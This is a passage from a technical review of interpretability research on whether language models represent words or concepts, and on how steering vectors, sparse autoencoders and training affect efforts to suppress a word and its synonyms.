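With 32 token heads disabled, the model also paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure." Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as a one-line list comprehension.

This resembles substitution, and a steering vector that interferes only with token-level copying might have the same result. The copying of English words also suggests that a word already in the prompt can reach the output by either route, so blocking only one may not suppress the word.

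However, disabling these heads affects the copying of every word, whereas steering targets one. The experiments also don't show how a model produces a word that isn't in the prompt. The results were less clear in Pythia, one of the four models. The two routes were also less distinct for single-token words, and many of the words people want to suppress are common enough to be single tokens.

### Meaning apart from language

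Translation is a stricter test, because *book* and the Italian *libro* share a meaning but not a token. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, one to translate *book* from German to Italian and the other to translate *lemon* from French to Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the same position in the second, one layer at a time.

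Copying the activation at layers up to 11 of 32 made little difference, and the model gave the Chinese word for *lemon*. When the activation was copied at layers 12 to about 16, the model gave the Italian word for *lemon*. At later layers, copying it led the model to give the Italian word for *book*. The output language therefore reaches the last position at around layer 12 and the concept at around layer 16.

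This order has two possible explanations. The model may store the concept separately from the language, or it may store a German version of *book* and have a procedure for translating German into Italian. In the first case, one can write the activation for a word in language i as a sum, c + lᵢ, where c is the concept and lᵢ the language. Averaging over k languages keeps the concept intact:

(1/k) Σ (c + lᵢ) = c + (1/k) Σ lᵢ

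If the model instead stored a separate version of the concept for each language, the average would be a mixture that the model might not be able to use.

Dumas and colleagues averaged activations for the same concept from prompts in five input languages and five output languages. They inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese translation prompt, at the end of the word to be translated. This made the correct Chinese word more likely than inserting activations from a single language pair did. Averaging over several prompts from the same language pair did not produce this gain, so it seems to come from combining languages. The researchers report similar results for six other models. The models could also define a concept from the averaged activations about as well as from the word itself.

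The concept-copying heads behave similarly. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the outputs of 80 of these heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, Llama 2 7B tended to give the Chinese word for the concept in the Spanish prompt. Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian prompt instead changed the output language to English and kept the German prompt's concept. This fits the earlier finding that function vectors built from French prompts push the answer into French.

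If the sum describes weddings too, subtracting c should make *wedding*, *boda* and the Italian *matrimonio* all less likely. A vector built only from English texts could be enough, because the language cancels out. If only the contrast texts include other languages, the vector also contains some of the difference between English and those languages, and subtracting it would push the output away from English.

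These predictions about suppression are inferences, because neither team tried to stop a model from expressing a concept. Dumas and colleagues also used simple concepts in explicit translation prompts, and they point out that words such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, might work differently. They added up the probabilities of all accepted translations, such as the French *magasin*, *boutique* and *commerce* for *shop*. This sum is the right way to measure a concept, but it doesn't show whether the probabilities of individual synonyms rise and fall together.

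### Concepts without a token of their own

*Marriage ceremony* and *tie the knot* have no row in the unembedding, so no single token's direction can represent them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) studies how models represent such expressions. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is *event horizon*, but the model first has to identify the object as a black hole. A method that reads only single tokens detects *black*, which doesn't distinguish *black hole* from *black coffee*.

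That method, the J-lens, is also useful for thinking about suppression. Let J be the average effect that a small change to the activation at a given layer has on the final activations at the same and later positions. Each token w then has a direction at that layer:

d(w) = JᵀΓu_w

Here u_w is the token's row in the unembedding and Γ is the learned part of the final rescaling. Subtracting a small vector αv should lower the token's score by about α(d(w)·v), apart from the change in the overall scale. This extends the last-layer calculation, α(u_w·v), to middle layers by including the average response of the layers in between. One could compare d(*wedding*)·v with d(*nuptials*)·v before steering the model, though Gong and colleagues don't use the J-lens this way. The estimate would be least reliable for strong edits and unusual contexts, because it relies on an average response to small changes.

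To represent a whole expression, the team asked the model to keep it in mind and then gave it an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." They read the activations during that sentence, subtracted the usual activations at those positions and averaged the differences. The model is no longer processing the expression's tokens during that sentence, so the activations mainly reflect information retained from earlier.

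The researchers tested this with 500 single-token words. They split each word in two, such as *airport* into *air* and *port*, and compared the resulting representation with the J-lens directions of all 500 original words. In five models, the closest match was the original word 98.0% to 99.8% of the time. Using the direction of the first fragment or the average of both fragments' directions instead found the original word at most 66.8% of the time. A model can therefore represent *airport* in nearly the same way whether it reads the word as one token or two.

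This shows that the representation doesn't depend on how the word splits into tokens, but synonyms may still have different representations. Repeating the test with *aerodrome* in place of *air* and *port* would check whether they do. An accurate match among 500 words suggests that the representation is quite specific to each word.

On 2,400 questions that required an unstated concept, the method ranked that concept among its top ten candidates 36.6% or 54.5% of the time, depending on which token-level lens it used. An earlier method that needs a ready-made list of concepts did so 21.7% of the time. Gong and colleagues report that replacing one concept's representation with another's shifts the model's answers in the expected direction, so later layers use these representations. A vector built this way might suppress *black hole* without affecting *black coffee*, though the team didn't test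 suppression.

### Features that depend on a few words

The evidence for token-level representation comes largely from sparse autoencoders. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines features that seem to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing texts that contain reasoning with texts that don't. But the reasoning texts also contain more words such as *wait*, *but* and *let*, so the comparison would also pick out a feature that responds only to those words.

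For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the team selected the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary web text. They found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active. In the main results, 23% to 66% showed a large effect, an increase of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

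Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. A language model proposed what each feature might respond to, wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased the reasoning texts that had activated it most. For every feature, the model found texts without reasoning that activated it and paraphrases of reasoning texts that kept the meaning but barely activated it.

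The paraphrases matter most for suppression, because subtracting a feature only when it is active will miss any rewording that switches it off. But the search had up to ten rounds to find a few exceptions, so it doesn't show how often ordinary paraphrases fail to activate the feature. Inserting tokens shows only that they are enough to activate a feature, which might respond to other wordings too. Reasoning is also a more complex target than *wedding*, so these percentages may not apply to features for ordinary concepts.

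Single words can affect a model's behaviour as well as its features. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) found that replacing one word in benign requests with a harmless synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models.

### Reading words and writing words

A feature can be tied to words because certain words in the text activate it, or because it makes certain words more likely in the output. Liu and Deng (2026) separate these two links in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, working from the weights alone. Multiplying the direction a feature reads by the input embeddings shows which tokens activate it. Applying the logit lens to the direction it writes shows which tokens it promotes. They count a feature as token-aligned if its top tokens resemble one another in spelling and in the model's vectors, and its effect is concentrated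 on a few tokens.

In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the first layers respond to particular input tokens, but hardly any do after the first third of the network. Features that promote particular output tokens are almost absent at the start and make up more than half of the features at the last layer. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to read and write tokens, so each test finds both kinds of feature, and the share that passes is high at both ends of the network and lower in the middle. The trend is more meaningful than the percentages, because Liu and Deng chose the cut-offs so that half the features at one layer would pass each test.

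Some token-aligned features promote more than one word. One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes *cold*, *chilled*, *frozen* and *freezer*. Another promotes *your* and its equivalents in Thai, Korean and Lithuanian. But a third promotes both *trust* and *distrust*, and a fourth promotes strings with little in common except spelling, such as *ex*, *exh* and *eks*. Subtracting the first feature should directly suppress several words for cold, while subtracting the last would affect words with no shared meaning. The spelling test probably undercounts clusters of true synonyms, since synonyms such as *nuptials* and *wedding* can be spelled very differently.

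Liu and Deng checked the predictions by deleting features from the running model. This changed the logit of a feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Deleting a comparison feature of similar size changed it by only 0.02 to 0.13. These effects are much larger than those Cho and colleagues found by deleting single-token features. One likely reason is that Liu and Deng tested each feature on the text that activated it most. They report the change only for the top token, so it isn't clear how much the logits of the other tokens in each cluster fell.

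### How contrast texts shape the result

How researchers build a vector can determine whether it appears to represent a word or a concept. In an invented example, the activation for every text about a wedding is the sum of c, the direction for the concept, and a separate direction for the expression the text uses. All directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The logit of each expression depends equally on c and on its own direction. The table shows how much each logit falls when researchers subtract the difference of means. The expression *marriage rites* appears in none of the texts.

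| Texts with the concept | Contrast texts | *wedding* | *nuptials* | *marriage rites* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weddings, always *wedding* | Other subjects | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weddings, five expressions equally often | Other subjects | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Weddings, always *wedding* | Weddings, always *nuptials* | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The second row has five expressions, including *wedding* and *nuptials*. Each expression's own direction appears in a fifth of the texts, so it adds 0.2 to the 1 that comes from the concept.

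The same model produces all three results. In the first row, the texts share one word, and *wedding* falls twice as much as its synonym. When the wording varies, the two fall almost equally, and so does an expression that was not in the texts used to build the vector. In the third row, the concept cancels out and *nuptials* becomes more likely. The choice of texts produces that last result, so the third test alone does not show that the model represents words rather than concepts.

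In the example, the concept and the word contribute equally, which is unlikely at every layer. The example still offers one explanation for why AutoLexSteer's averaged vectors affected held-out words less than source words, though those vectors also promoted a replacement.

### Why dictionaries favour words

Sparse autoencoders add a bias of their own, because their training penalises them for using many features at once. Ma and colleagues show how this can preserve a cue word and discard the meaning that goes with it. They write the activation for a text as:

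h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ represents a cue word that every text contains. The vector g represents everything that varies between texts with the same meaning, and it is spread at random over many other directions. A standard sparsity penalty with weight λ shrinks every component by λ/2 and removes any component smaller than λ/2.

Suppose a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its squared size. If g is spread over 100 directions, a typical component is 0.1, which is below the cut-off of 0.2, and only about 1% of g's squared size survives. If g is spread over four directions, a typical component is 0.5 and about half of g's squared size survives. Ma and colleagues prove that the surviving part of g shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows, even if the autoencoder has learned exactly the right directions.

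This argument applies best to complex behaviours, which can take many forms. The translation experiments suggest that a simple concept may have its own stable direction, which would survive the penalty as easily as a cue word does. The theory therefore gives more reason to distrust a feature for *reasoning* than one for *lemon*.

A second bias comes from training on one token position at a time. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with others trained on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. One version, Mean-Chunk, averages the activations across a chunk and learns to reconstruct the average. Another, Cross-Chunk, learns to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document. In a chunk of 128 tokens, a detail present at one position makes up less than 1% of the average, while the subject can influence most positions. Predicting a neighbouring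 chunk favours the subject even more, because two passages on the same subject may use different words.

| Test | Token-level | Chunk-level |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen features that represent a high-level concept | 17.2% | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) |
| Passages with backtracking detected after removing cue words | Under 5% | 66% (Mean-Chunk) |
| Related passage ranked in the top five despite few shared words | 64.1% | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) |

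Backtracking means abandoning a plan and trying another. Text can show backtracking without the usual cue word *wait*, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another." The word also appears in text with no backtracking, such as "Please wait by the entrance." Features from chunks were much better at recognising backtracking without the cue word. All the dictionaries came from the same layer of the same model, so differences in what the model represents can't explain this gap. The concept was present in the activations, but the token-level features selected to detect it relied on cue words.

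The comparison covers only layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, and neither chunk-level version is best at everything. On the original reasoning passages, with cue words included, one of the token-level dictionaries detected the most. *Beyond Token Scale* tested steering by adding features to the activations and keeping each feature's best score over several strengths. Mean-Chunk scored highest, but the test doesn't show whether subtracting one of its features would suppress several wordings of a concept. A direction learned from an average might also be less effective at the single position where the model is about to write *wedding*.

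### How training splits probability among synonyms

Standard training encourages models to distinguish between words with similar meanings, because it rewards only the word that comes next in the text. Zheng and Shani (2026), in *Conceptizer*, give the example of a text that reads "practice the following sun" and continues with *safety*. The model they examined gave *safety* and *protection* a probability of 32% each, but standard training counts *protection* as a mistake.

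For each prediction, training pushes the observed word's logit up in proportion to 1 − p and every other word's logit down in proportion to p, where p is that word's current probability. Here the push is +0.68 for *safety* and −0.32 for *protection*. An unrelated word with the same probability as *protection* would also get −0.32.

Training can still preserve the connection between synonyms. When a text continues with *protection* instead, training pushes the other way. Over many texts, the model learns how often each word appears in a given context. Since similar contexts predict both words, the model can reduce computation by working out what they have in common once and using it for both. This would produce separate scores at the output and a shared representation earlier on, although the example alone doesn't prove it.

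Because of this split, the model can readily substitute *protection* when someone bans *safety*. To suppress both words, the edit would have to act on something they share or on each one separately.

Zheng and Shani tried to make models learn shared meanings directly. They used language models and WordNet to propose synonyms for words in real sentences, and another language model to reject those that didn't fit. They then grouped the results into 9,061 concepts. Further training still rewarded the model for predicting the next word, but also for assigning probability to the right concept.

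They applied this to nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On new text, the total probability of the accepted synonyms was typically 2.2 to 3.1 times as high as after further training on next-word prediction alone. In the smallest Llama model, it rose from 0.216% to 0.464%. Training with randomly assigned synonyms raised it to 0.313%, so the correct grouping accounts for only part of the gain. The same language model selected the synonyms for both training and testing, which may favour the method.

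Training that makes synonyms more likely could make suppression harder if a steering vector affects only one of them. If the training also gives synonyms a more consistent shared direction, the whole concept could become easier to suppress. Zheng and Shani didn't steer their models, so neither possibility has direct support.

Their data also show why a concept set may need to depend on context. Across 25 sentences containing *safety*, the judging model accepted *protection* as a replacement every time, *security* 22 times and *care* only twice. It rejected *security* in the sentence about the sun, where a fixed synonym list would still count it as a substitute.

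### Choosing a layer and contrast texts

The studies locate words and concepts at different depths, though they used different models and definitions.

| Study | Model | Where it found words | Where it found concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feucht and colleagues | Four models | Scattered, more often late | Early to middle layers |
| Dumas and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | – | At the last position from about layer 16 of 32 |
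| Liu and Deng | Llama 3.1 8B | Input words early, output words late | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | Early and late layers | Least dependence on single tokens in middle layers |

The pattern suggests that concepts are best suppressed at a middle layer and single words at a late layer. This is an inference, since none of these studies subtracted the same vector at several layers and counted how often synonyms appeared.

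The right layer may also depend on whether steering uses subtraction or projection removal. In the translation experiments, the concept reached the last position only at about layer 16. Projection removal at that position in layer 10 would therefore remove little of the concept, and later attention heads could still bring it in from earlier tokens. Subtraction at layer 10 could still work, because the residual stream carries −αv to later layers, where it partly offsets the concept. Projection removal at every prompt token might also work, since it could remove the concept before the attention heads copy it. These predictions apply most directly to prompts that contain the concept, as a translation prompt does.

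The invented example suggests that a vector will suppress a concept better if it is computed from texts that express the concept in many ways, including some that never name it. Texts in several languages should help too, as long as the contrast texts use the same mix of languages. Otherwise the vector will also steer the model toward one language over another. Averaging activations over whole passages, as the chunk-level dictionaries do, may further reduce the influence of individual words.

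To suppress only the word *wedding*, the contrast texts should also be about weddings, so that the concept cancels out, but they should use several other expressions for it. Using five expressions divides the push towards substitutes among them, so in the invented example each synonym's logit rises by 0.2 instead of 1.

Sparing related subjects is harder. Adding texts about christenings to the contrast set removes from the vector what christenings share with weddings, such as churches and families. But subtracting the vector may then make the model write about christenings more often, as sad contrast texts made *sad* more likely. Keeping christening texts to a small share of a contrast set that covers many other subjects should limit this effect, but it also leaves more of the shared material in the vector.
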